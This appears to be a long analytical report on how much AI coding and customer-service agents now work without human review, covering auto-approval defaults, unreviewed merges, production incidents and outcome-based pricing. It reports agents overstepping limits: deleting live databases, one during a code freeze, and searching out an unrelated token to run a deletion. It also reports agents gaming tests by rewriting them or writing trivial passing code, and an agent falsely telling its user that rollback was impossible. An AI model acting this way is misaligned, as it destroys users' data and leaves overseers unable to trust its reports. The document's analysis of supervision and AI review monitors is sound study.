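The companies' designs are similar in other ways. Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI had also seen users bypass the prompts, and found that a sizable minority of its own users allowed every command beginning with "python". By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed. OpenAI (2026) describes it as one of several layers of protection there, alongside fixed rules, limits on network access and logs that the security team can examine.

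OpenAI trusted machine review enough to use it heavily in its own work but made it optional for customers, which leaves more of the responsibility with those who turn it on. Anthropic took on more of that responsibility by making auto mode the default.

### How much the change of default reveals

The new default is easy to verify. Anthropic announced the change in advance, it took effect on a known date, and anyone with an account can open a new session and see which mode it starts in. Hidden workers could hardly be approving the commands instead, because they would have to judge a vast number of them fast enough that programmers didn't notice the wait.

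It also exposes Anthropic to blame. If Claude Code wipes a customer's files after the customer chose to skip permissions, Anthropic can point to the warning in the option's name, but it has no such defence if the customer never touched the settings. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and team users for the classifier's computing, so it pays a little for each review. But this cost is the same whether users watch the agent closely or ignore it, so by Spence's condition an outsider can't infer from it which they do.

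However, a default is easy to reverse. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that waited 60 seconds for the user to answer a question, then continued if no answer came. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticised the change at length and found that Anthropic had documented it only afterwards. The change went further than auto mode because Claude Code could continue without the user's answer and without a second model deciding in the user's place. Anthropic withdrew the timeout as a default two versions later.

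The release that withdrew it also renamed the mode that asks before acting from "default" to "Manual", according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, a copy of the official release notes. About six weeks later, that mode was no longer the default. The new name was weak evidence that this would happen, and few people would have predicted it at the time, but outsiders could easily notice the renaming.

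The actions that the default permits can also change while its name stays the same, so recording only that auto mode is on would miss such a change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main version among the actions the classifier would block. By October, according to its documentation, auto mode allowed this by default unless something in the code itself looked dangerous.

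The most serious objection is that the default may only have made official what users were already doing. A quarter of sessions already began with permissions off, and auto mode adds a check to those. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou had built his own version before Anthropic offered one. It sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed the rest to a person. The default reduced supervision only for users who had been reading the prompts, and Anthropic's evidence suggests there weren't many of them.

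How people spend the time that auto mode frees is a better guide to whether anyone is watching. Zhou told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Anthropic chose whom to interview, so such overnight runs may be rare. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. But her article appeared a week before auto mode became the default, so the figure doesn't cover people who use it without having chosen it.

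The change is therefore strong evidence that approving each action is ceasing to be the normal way to supervise a coding agent, but much weaker evidence that nobody supervises the agent at all. Zhou's three pull requests still had to pass a review before they became part of the product. Work outside programming often has no such later check. Zhou goes back to manual approval when Claude's comments will go to colleagues, and Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health-technology company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The October extension to Claude's other apps may reduce supervision more than the August change did, because a later review can't stop an email that an agent has already sent.

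## StrongDM's software factory: merging code that no person has reviewed

A coding agent that runs all night in auto mode still counts as supervised if a programmer reviews its code before it is merged into the product. In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' computer systems, formed a small team that banned such reviews. Anthropic has moved in the same direction more gradually, by using software to select which changes a person must approve.

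### From code to customers

To change a product, a programmer usually edits a separate copy of the code and then submits the change as a pull request. People can now withdraw from any step between the idea for a change and its release to customers.

| Step | Ordinary practice | With no person |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A programmer writes the change | An agent writes it from a description |
| Test | Software runs tests that programmers wrote | An agent writes the tests too |
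| Review | A colleague reads the change and approves it | A second AI system reads it, or nobody does |
| Merge | Someone adds the approved change to the main code | Software adds it once the checks pass |
| Deploy | Software installs the new version on the live system | The same |

Companies automated much of their testing and deployment long before AI agents existed, so an outsider learns little from seeing those steps run unattended. Code review stayed manual the longest. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes it as the one step that is still expensive, because agents generate and test code for almost nothing while human attention stays limited.

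Merged code doesn't always reach customers immediately. If a company releases a new version every Friday, a tester can try it on Thursday and stop the release if there's a problem. If the company deploys every merge automatically, the review is a person's last chance to stop the change.

### Specifications, scenarios and simulated services

StrongDM's team consisted of Jay Taylor, Navan Chauhan and Justin McCarthy, who co-founded the company and ran its technology. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) writes that the team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. Instead, people supply specifications, which describe what the software should do, and scenarios, which describe how somebody would use it from start to finish. Agents write the code, run it through the scenarios and revise it until the results are good enough.

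The team began with no handwritten code and no tests, and did not get far. Adding tests helped, but the agents soon found shortcuts. For example, if a test checks that a function returns "true" when an employee is entitled to open a file, an agent can pass it with a function that returns "true" for everybody. The tests were also in the same codebase as the product, so an agent could rewrite a test to suit its code.

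StrongDM's remedy was to keep many of the scenarios outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set in machine learning, which is data that developers keep back during training so that they can later find out whether a model has learned anything general. A function that lets everybody in would fail the first hidden scenario in which a former employee tries to log on. An AI model judges the runs, and the team combines its verdicts into a score called satisfaction:

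satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

The product had to work with services such as Okta, which handles company log-ins, and the chat program Slack. Running so many scenarios against the real services would have exceeded their usage limits, so agents built working imitations of six of them. With these, StrongDM could run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service. Taylor aimed for complete compatibility and checked the imitations against the public software that other programs use to connect to each service.

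### The limits of hidden scenarios

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) reports on a visit to the team in October 2025. He likens the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, an expensive but very effective way to find faults. Hiding the scenarios addresses the crudest form of the worry that agents write both the code and its tests, because an agent cannot tailor its code to a test it has never seen.

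But the agents can learn about the hidden scenarios indirectly. If they receive a score after every attempt and keep revising until it is high enough, they gradually fit their code to the scenarios. Machine-learning researchers limit this problem by rarely using a holdout set, whereas StrongDM's agents ran scenarios constantly as they built. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a similar objection based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

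The Stanford commentary also objects that the AI judge may share the agents' blind spots, as Claude Code's classifier may. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 10 of every 1,000 changes, and the judge misses one mistake in ten, so one gets through. If the judge shares the misconceptions behind half of those mistakes, it will miss all five of them and one in ten of the other five, letting through 5.5 on average.

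Some evidence suggests that a different model catches bugs the first one missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 51 reviews in which a second model checked a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. The counts come from one developer's logs, so the rate may be very different elsewhere.

A satisfaction score also treats all failures alike. If 100 of 5,000 runs fail, the score is 98% whether users met a slow page or a stranger got into the payroll. This is a particular problem for security software, because attackers look for behaviour that no description of a normal user would include. Willison says security software is the last thing he would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

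Willison also worries about the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison calculates as $20,000 a month. This spending is weak evidence that the code goes unreviewed, because the bill would be the same if the three engineers secretly read every line.

The Stanford commentary raises the question of who is liable when a fault that no person saw lets an intruder in. It also points out that customers who learn how the software was made have no standard for judging whether a satisfaction score is high enough. Vendors still sell such software under the "as is" disclaimers they used when people wrote it. The commentary describes a possible warranty tied to satisfaction scores, but notes that nobody has offered one. Such a warranty would be much stronger evidence of a vendor's confidence than a manifesto, because the vendor would have to pay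 if the software failed.

### After the sale of StrongDM

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, a month after McCarthy published his account. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) presents the deal as a way to control what people and AI agents can access. StrongDM now describes its product as part of Delinea's. It is unclear whether the factory still runs. Delinea bought an established business with well-known customers, so the sale is not evidence for or against three engineers' working methods.

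McCarthy also does not say in this account how much of the software StrongDM sold came from the factory. The team published a program of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversation histories. Anyone can inspect that code, but they can't tell from it whether somebody at StrongDM read it first.

Other factories have had mixed results. Osmani describes one that Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran for about four months without anyone reading the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual work to trace. Osmani blames what he calls comprehension debt, the growing gap between the amount of code and the amount that anyone understands. Tests can keep passing while this gap widens, so problems surface late.

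Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) gives a more positive report of a factory that relies on layers of automated checks, with ways to escalate a problem. The factory merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November. Defects that needed an urgent fix fell from seven in August to one in November. These results are encouraging, but they cover a short period and don't count faults that nobody has noticed or that could wait for an ordinary fix.

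Accidentally in Code finds that adding a software factory to an existing team is much harder than building one from scratch. Metro operators had the same experience with driverless trains. StrongDM's team was new, so it had no review procedure to remove.

### Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic kept its human reviewers when it added automated code review. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a tool that sends several agents to look for bugs in a pull request. Anthropic ran the tool on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool did not approve pull requests, a decision that was "still a human call".

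That decision was becoming harder to make well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But line counts are a reasonable measure of the burden on reviewers, who have to read the code.

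If an engineer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take 32 hours. Reviewers can avoid this only by reading faster, reading selectively or relying on a machine's summary. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, and by March its customers had already told it that many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read closely. At that volume, an approval is weak evidence that a person read the change.

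The best argument for machine review is that it would have caught bugs that Anthropic's engineers missed. The company went back over the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

However, it does not show that machines review better than people, because the sample contains only bugs that the engineers missed. If people had caught 80 of 100 bugs and the machine could catch about seven of the other 20, the result would not show how many of the 80 the machine would have missed. It supports adding a machine reviewer, but provides little evidence about whether to remove the human one.

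By October, the team that makes Claude Code was nevertheless removing some human reviews. Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt (2026) write in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to minimize human review time without raising the number of incidents or "reverts", merged changes that the team later undoes. In the process paddo describes, Claude tests its own change, then other agents look for bugs and vote on each finding. Failed tests and open security findings block the merge. Finally, a classifier reads the change and decides how many approvals it needs, which can be zero.

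The Claude Code team aims to involve at most one person in each pull request, according to Human Coders News' *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (2026). Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the figures were exactly double and exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. Revert counts can also miss bad changes, because a team whose agents write quickly may fix them with another pull request instead.

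InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head, and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team therefore also risks the comprehension debt that Osmani warned about in July, although its reviewers still read some of the changes.

Anthropic now sells a version of this arrangement. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests under a customer's policy. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had called approval a human decision. The customer writes a rule file specifying who must approve which changes, and Claude can give the approval itself, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship*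 (2026). GitHub, which hosts most public code, had introduced the same ability for its Copilot agent in September.

### How often agents' code merges without a human reviewer

GitHub records who comments on a public pull request and who approves it, so researchers can count the changes that no person appears to have reviewed. Their results differ widely, mainly because they define "reviewed" differently.

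Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 38% to 51%. Amplifying counts a reviewer only if they are neither a bot nor the pull request's author. If a developer has an agent write some code, reads it carefully and submits it under their own name, it counts as unreviewed unless someone else reviews it.

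Human review looks rarer in a much larger sample. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents. About 61% had no recorded review, AI alone had reviewed most of the others, and only 16% had any review by a person. But in projects that had pull requests by both agents and people, human review was about equally common for both, at 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

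But in the same projects, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. The study's category for ordinary human review also includes remarks as brief as "thanks".

Pull requests that only AI has reviewed often go unmerged. Among 3,109 pull requests in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Many of the unmerged pull requests were abandoned, so a pull request without a human reviewer may be one that nobody wanted.

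The best data on merges come from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, who collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 projects. They recorded which people took part in each discussion. For the average project, the merged pull requests divide as follows:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
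|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, against 48% of people's. If that person counts as the author, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The person who ran the agent should count when measuring whether anyone supervised it, because they could have stopped the change. The more relevant figure is therefore the 34.5% of agents' pull requests that had no independent reviewer under the first reading, though someone who commented did not necessarily read the code.

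When all the projects' pull requests are pooled, the share of agents' merged public work that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's work. The 12% figure is lower than the average in the table because pooling gives large projects more weight and the figure excludes the early months. One plausible explanation for the fall is that enthusiasts working alone adopted agents first and larger teams with review rules followed. The data end before Anthropic and GitHub let their agents approve changes, so the trend may have reversed since.

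*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests, but it cannot give a rate of unreviewed merges because it included only pull requests with a review, and a review by an AI counted. It is more useful for showing how people now review code. When agents began the review or several agents took part, they usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

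Zhong and colleagues found faster decisions in many of the projects where agents took part, but no improvement in review quality. They measured quality by warning signs in the process, not by bugs. The main sign that worsened was repeated use of the same reviewer, which is almost unavoidable when a project sends everything to one AI tool, so the finding is weak evidence that the code got worse.

### Signs that nobody is reading

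Merge rules are the most useful thing for an outsider to check. A rule file that lets Claude approve changes is stored in the project, so anyone can read it in a public repository and see when it changed. A project's decision to drop its requirement for human approval is stronger evidence of unsupervised merging than a low count of reviewers, because people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

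Most commercial code is private, so outsiders depend on what companies tell them about it. StrongDM's statement that nobody reads the code deserves some trust, because the company sells security products to cautious buyers who may not like to hear it. But the statement also brought three engineers a great deal of attention, and outsiders could not tell if the engineers were in fact reading the code.

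Presto hid workers who were doing the machine's job. With code review, a company is more likely to hide that nobody read the code by having a person approve it. A company that pays people to read code has little reason to deny it, but one whose staff have stopped reading may still have them approve changes to reassure customers and auditors. The new AI approvals could make such records more accurate. If a company lets Claude approve the changes that its staff used to approve without reading, its recorded rate of human review will fall sharply even though its staff read no less code than before.

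The volume of merged changes is harder to disguise. If the two people behind November's 931 pull requests had each spent 160 hours that month only on review, they would have had about 21 minutes for each one. Their factory also merges changes around the clock, even when two people in one city would normally be asleep. A few night merges are weak evidence, because a change that merges at 4 a.m. may have been approved the evening before. A steady output larger than the staff could read is much better evidence that changes are merging without review, and on a public project anyone can calculate it from the dates and names. But the calculation covers only changes that pass through a pull request, and an agent with write access to a production system can alter it without one.

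## Replit, Amazon and PocketOS: agents with write access to production systems

A project that merges code without review can still restore the earlier version if a change goes wrong. But an agent with write access to a production system can immediately change or delete live data, and there may be no earlier version to restore. In the accidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, the agent could do more than the people using it had realised.

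### Credentials, scope and undoing a change

To change a live system, a program presents a credential, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a password). The system checks the credential, not who is using it, so telling an agent not to delete anything doesn't change what its token allows. The cloud host Railway explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that its programming interface, or API, carries out any request with a valid token, whether from a scheduled script or an AI agent.

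A credential's scope is the set of systems and actions it works for. Railway offers tokens for a customer's whole account, one workspace or one project, and customers can limit a project token to a single environment, such as a test environment. A credential's lifetime also matters, because any agent that can read a file containing a long-lived token can use that token, whether or not anyone meant to give it access. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes a safer arrangement, in which an agent gets view-only access to selected parts of a system, the customer can revoke that access, and there is no long-lived credential to find.

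Whether a change can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. In early 2026, a Railway customer who deleted a database volume (the disk that holds the data) through the website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The same deletion sent through the API took effect immediately. A change can also be reversed too late to prevent disruption. If a car-rental firm recovers Saturday's bookings on Monday, it has already had to serve Saturday's customers without them.

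### Replit's shared database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps from plain-language descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it in July 2025. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

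The agent had this access because Replit's design used the same database for development and live data and let the agent write to it directly. Replit therefore knew how the databases were arranged, but SaaStr writes that it never imagined the two were the same. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

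The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Both statements were false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as saying it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", though the project was nine days old. An agent's account of its own failure is generated text, not a log, so it is weak evidence of what happened and even weaker evidence of why it happened.

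### Amazon's Kiro and the misconfigured role

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour disruption. The Financial Times reported this in early 2026, and The Decoder summarised the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon never made its internal report public.

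The term "AWS outage" greatly overstates the incident. Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The dispute is about interrupted service and does not involve lost data.

Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and told The Stack that this was not "an AI autonomy issue". But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

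These accounts are largely compatible. An overly broad role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, and Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. The role doesn't explain why Kiro chose deletion or why nobody stopped it. If the employee is right, Amazon's engineers deliberately let Kiro act without intervening, although the company hadn't meant to give it such broad permissions.

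The Decoder reports that employees also described a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Outsiders can't settle this without the internal records.

### The token that deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume on Railway. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

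The agent had no suitable token for this, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that nobody at the company knew the token could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, so someone watching the agent would have had almost no chance to step in. Only a check before the command ran would likely have helped.

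Crane wrote his post about 30 hours later, and later information contradicts parts of it:

| Crane's account | What Railway or later reporting adds |
|---|---|
| Every Railway token gives full access | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| The newest recoverable backup was three months old | Railway recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full |
| The volume's backups went with it | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |

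Crane's complaint about tokens was still partly justified. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. None of the three token types he lists is limited to one kind of action, such as changing a web address, so even the narrowest would have allowed more than the job required.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the recovery, which also came too late to prevent all the harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

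### What the companies changed afterwards

| Company | Change | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent can no longer edit the live database | It can read live data and prepare structural changes for the user to approve |
| Amazon | Production access requires peer review | Unclear, because Amazon did not define the review |
| Railway | Deletions through the API can be undone for 48 hours | An agent with the right token can still start a deletion without approval |

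Replit most clearly withdrew its agent's direct write access to production data. According to SaaStr, Masad announced separate development and production databases within 72 hours. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that the agent now reads live data through a copy it can't alter. The agent can still restructure the development database, for example by deleting a column, and the change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Moving everyone to separate databases has taken longer than announcing them, and Replit still tells users how to check whether an older app uses the same database for development and production.

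Amazon kept the agent but put a person back in the process. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. A colleague who approves an engineer's access once a month provides much less supervision than one who approves each deletion. Amazon also had a reason not to slow the work down, because its leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tool, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

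Railway's response relies least on people. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. Railway instead added a two-day delay before data and its backups are permanently deleted, and promised to make the choice of token clearer. The delay is a sensible protection against accidents and would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, but it counts as supervision only if somebody notices the deletion in that time.

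### How AWS's operations agent gets permission

AWS also sells DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' live cloud services by reading their settings, performance data and logs. AWS has advised customers to grant it read-only permissions and to avoid any that would let it modify or delete resources.

In June 2026 AWS added a way for the agent to make changes. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for "operator-approved mutations", meaning changes a person has approved. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried the feature in August and reported in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that the role allowing changes is unset by default. Even after a customer sets it, the agent needs a person's approval for every change.

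The customer's role sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions, but when the agent acts, it receives permission only for the operation that the person approved. In Classmethod's test, the agent proposed a repair to a network route, waited for approval and then carried it out. AWS blocked a change to a firewall rule because it wasn't on the list of supported actions. The PocketOS token neither required approval nor limited the agent to specific operations.

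AWS would presumably sell more if its agent could safely repair systems overnight with nobody on call. So its decision to require approval each time is fairly credible evidence that it doesn't yet consider unsupervised changes safe enough to offer as standard. Still, the June addition lets the agent act on faults as well as investigate them, if the customer approves.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of AWS Greenlight, a service that could reduce the need for approvals. It turns a customer's limits into formal rules and uses mathematical logic to prove that an agent will stay within them, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). A proof can cover every situation the rules describe, including those that no tester thought to try.

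But a proof doesn't show that the customer chose the right rules. Suppose a rule lets an agent delete test volumes but not live ones. If somebody has labelled a live volume as a test volume, the agent can delete it without breaking the rule. Wheatley reports that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions, so the launch is stronger evidence of demand for unsupervised agents than of their use. Customers turning off approvals after adopting Greenlight would be much better evidence of use.

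Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though Claude Code's automated reviewer has stopped some serious mistakes inside the company. In one session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which programs run on shared servers) and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. People made much the same mistake at Amazon and PocketOS. If a company lets agents assign permissions, it can end up with overly broad credentials that no person chose.

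### Accidents as evidence

An accident proves that an agent had access, but not that anyone chose to stop supervising it. Lemkin didn't know that his agent could reach live data, and Crane didn't know what his token could do. Lemkin also worked with the agent for more than 100 hours, so he wasn't absent. Only the Amazon case includes a report that people deliberately left an agent to act alone, and that report comes from unnamed employees.

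The access an agent keeps after a failure is more informative than the access it had before, because the company now knows what the agent can do. If the company leaves the agent able to delete live data and adds no approval step, it has accepted the risk of a repeat, including any loss that insurance won't cover.

None of the three cases clearly passes this test. Replit withdrew the agent's access, and Amazon added a human check. Railway kept the ability to delete without approval, but that choice applies to all its customers, and each customer still decides whether to give an agent a token. Lemkin seems to have knowingly kept the access when he went back to Replit on 19 July, before the company had separated the databases, but he was at the keyboard and complained publicly the next day that he couldn't enforce a code freeze. SaaStr's continuing relationship with Replit is weak evidence about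 the agent's safety, because Replit became a top-tier sponsor of SaaStr's 2026 conference.

These cases may be a biased sample. The public hears about failures that are dramatic or whose victims have an audience, and a company under public pressure is more likely to announce new restrictions. Suppose agents damage live data at 100 companies and ten of the cases become public. All ten companies restrict their agents, but half of the other 90 change nothing. Someone who looked only at the public cases would conclude that no company lets its agents keep unsupervised write access after a failure, when 45% do.

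There are hints of such hidden cases. Amazon's became public only because employees talked. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. The report is unverified and drew no replies. Railway says this agent submits every destructive operation for the user's review, so the safeguard may have failed, or the user may have approved the deletion without realising it.

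The bias also makes accidents a poor measure of how risky agents are. More deletions could mean that companies have become careless, or only that many more of them use agents, and press reports don't give the number of tasks that went well. Anthropic's figures on flagged Claude Code sessions don't depend on which incidents journalists choose to cover, but they do depend on which sessions the company's own safety systems flag.

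The objection therefore seriously weakens any estimate of how common unsupervised write access is. It matters less for vendors' published defaults, which outsiders can read even when nothing has gone wrong. Replit currently bars its agent from editing live databases, and AWS requires a person to approve each change its operations agent makes. Either company dropping its restriction would be better evidence of a shift toward unsupervised operation than another incident in which an agent deleted a database.

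## Intercom's Fin: payment per resolved case and vendor guarantees

When an AI agent makes a mistake, the customer usually bears the loss. Some vendors take on a little of that risk through outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays for each finished result rather than for each user, hour or unit of computing. The best-known example is Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone. The software company Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case and has since renamed itself Fin. The business-software company Salesforce completed its purchase of Intercom on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026). *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the price as $3.6 billion.

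Intercom had a practical reason to stop charging by the user, because its revenue would fall as Fin improved and customers needed fewer service staff. Stripe, the payments company that handles Intercom's billing, gives the example of a customer with 1,000 service staff that might eventually need only 200. Intercom also rejected charging per conversation, because a conversation can end without helping anybody.

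### What counts as resolved

Intercom records a confirmed resolution if a customer replies "that helped" after Fin's last answer, and an assumed resolution if the customer leaves without asking for more help. It charges 99 cents for either. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's billing guide, confirms that the charge applies even when a frustrated customer just leaves. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer worked, which doesn't match the current terms.

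| What happens | What Intercom charges |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | $0.99 |
| Fin answers and the customer goes silent | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer goes silent | Nothing |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the case to a person | Nothing |
| Fin passes the case to a person because the buyer's procedure for that task requires it | $0.99 |
| Fin decides that a sales prospect meets the buyer's criteria | $9.99 |

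Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if the customer gives up and phones the company instead. A case is normally free if the customer asks for a person. However, if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a handover and the customer goes silent at that point, the case counts as resolved.

The rule for phone calls is even looser. A call counts as resolved once the caller has asked a question, received at least one answer and hung up.

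Until March 2026, Intercom did not charge for passing a case to a person. It then began charging for handoffs the buyer had designed, such as when Fin collects the details of a disputed payment and sends them to the billing team (Intercom, 2026). The charge is reasonable because Fin did what the buyer asked, but a paid outcome no longer implies that Fin finished the case alone. Estimates of unsupervised cases based on Fin's revenue will therefore now be too high.

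Even a case that counts as resolved may have involved the buyer's staff. Intercom still charges for a resolution if an employee takes over or closes the conversation after Fin has answered, as long as the customer hasn't asked for more help.

### The published resolution rate

| Date | Rate | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | Average at launch |
| By April 2025 | 51% | "Out of the box" |
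| March 2026 | 67% | Average across more than 7,000 customers |
| June 2026 | 76% | Average share of support volume |

Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* gives the first and last figures, and Salesforce repeated the 76% when it announced the purchase. The 51% comes from a customer story by Anthropic, whose models Fin used at the time, and the 67% comes from CallSphere's *Intercom Fin AI's 67% Resolution Rate* (2026).

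Fin has almost certainly improved a great deal, but these figures don't form a consistent series. An "out of the box" rate leaves out the improvement that customers get by adjusting Fin to their business, and a share of all support volume isn't necessarily the same as a share of the conversations Fin joined. The nine-point rise between March and June is suspiciously fast. A better model or a change in what Intercom measured could explain it, but the new charge for handoffs can't, because Intercom leaves handoffs out of the rate.

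All four figures also include customers who went silent. If 20 of every 100 cases recorded as resolved came from customers who gave up, the true rate would be about 61% instead of 76%, and the buyer would be paying $1.24 for each problem solved.

### How much hidden labour the price allows

A vendor that secretly employs people, as Presto and Nate did, has to pay them out of what it charges, so a low price per result limits how many it can employ. Suppose an agent resolves 60 of every 100 conversations, computing costs 20 cents per conversation, resolved or not, and a hidden worker costs $3 per case. That worker is cheap, since Sacra's *AI support moves to per-resolution pricing* puts the usual cost of a case handled by a person at $10 to $15.

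| Per 100 conversations | Fees | Computing | Workers | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution, no hidden workers | $59.40 | $20 | $0 | $39.40 |
| $0.99, workers finish half the resolved cases | $59.40 | $20 | $90 | −$50.60 |
| $2 per resolution, workers finish half | $120 | $20 | $90 | $10 |
| $0.99, a worker glances at every resolved case | $59.40 | $20 | $6 | $33.40 |

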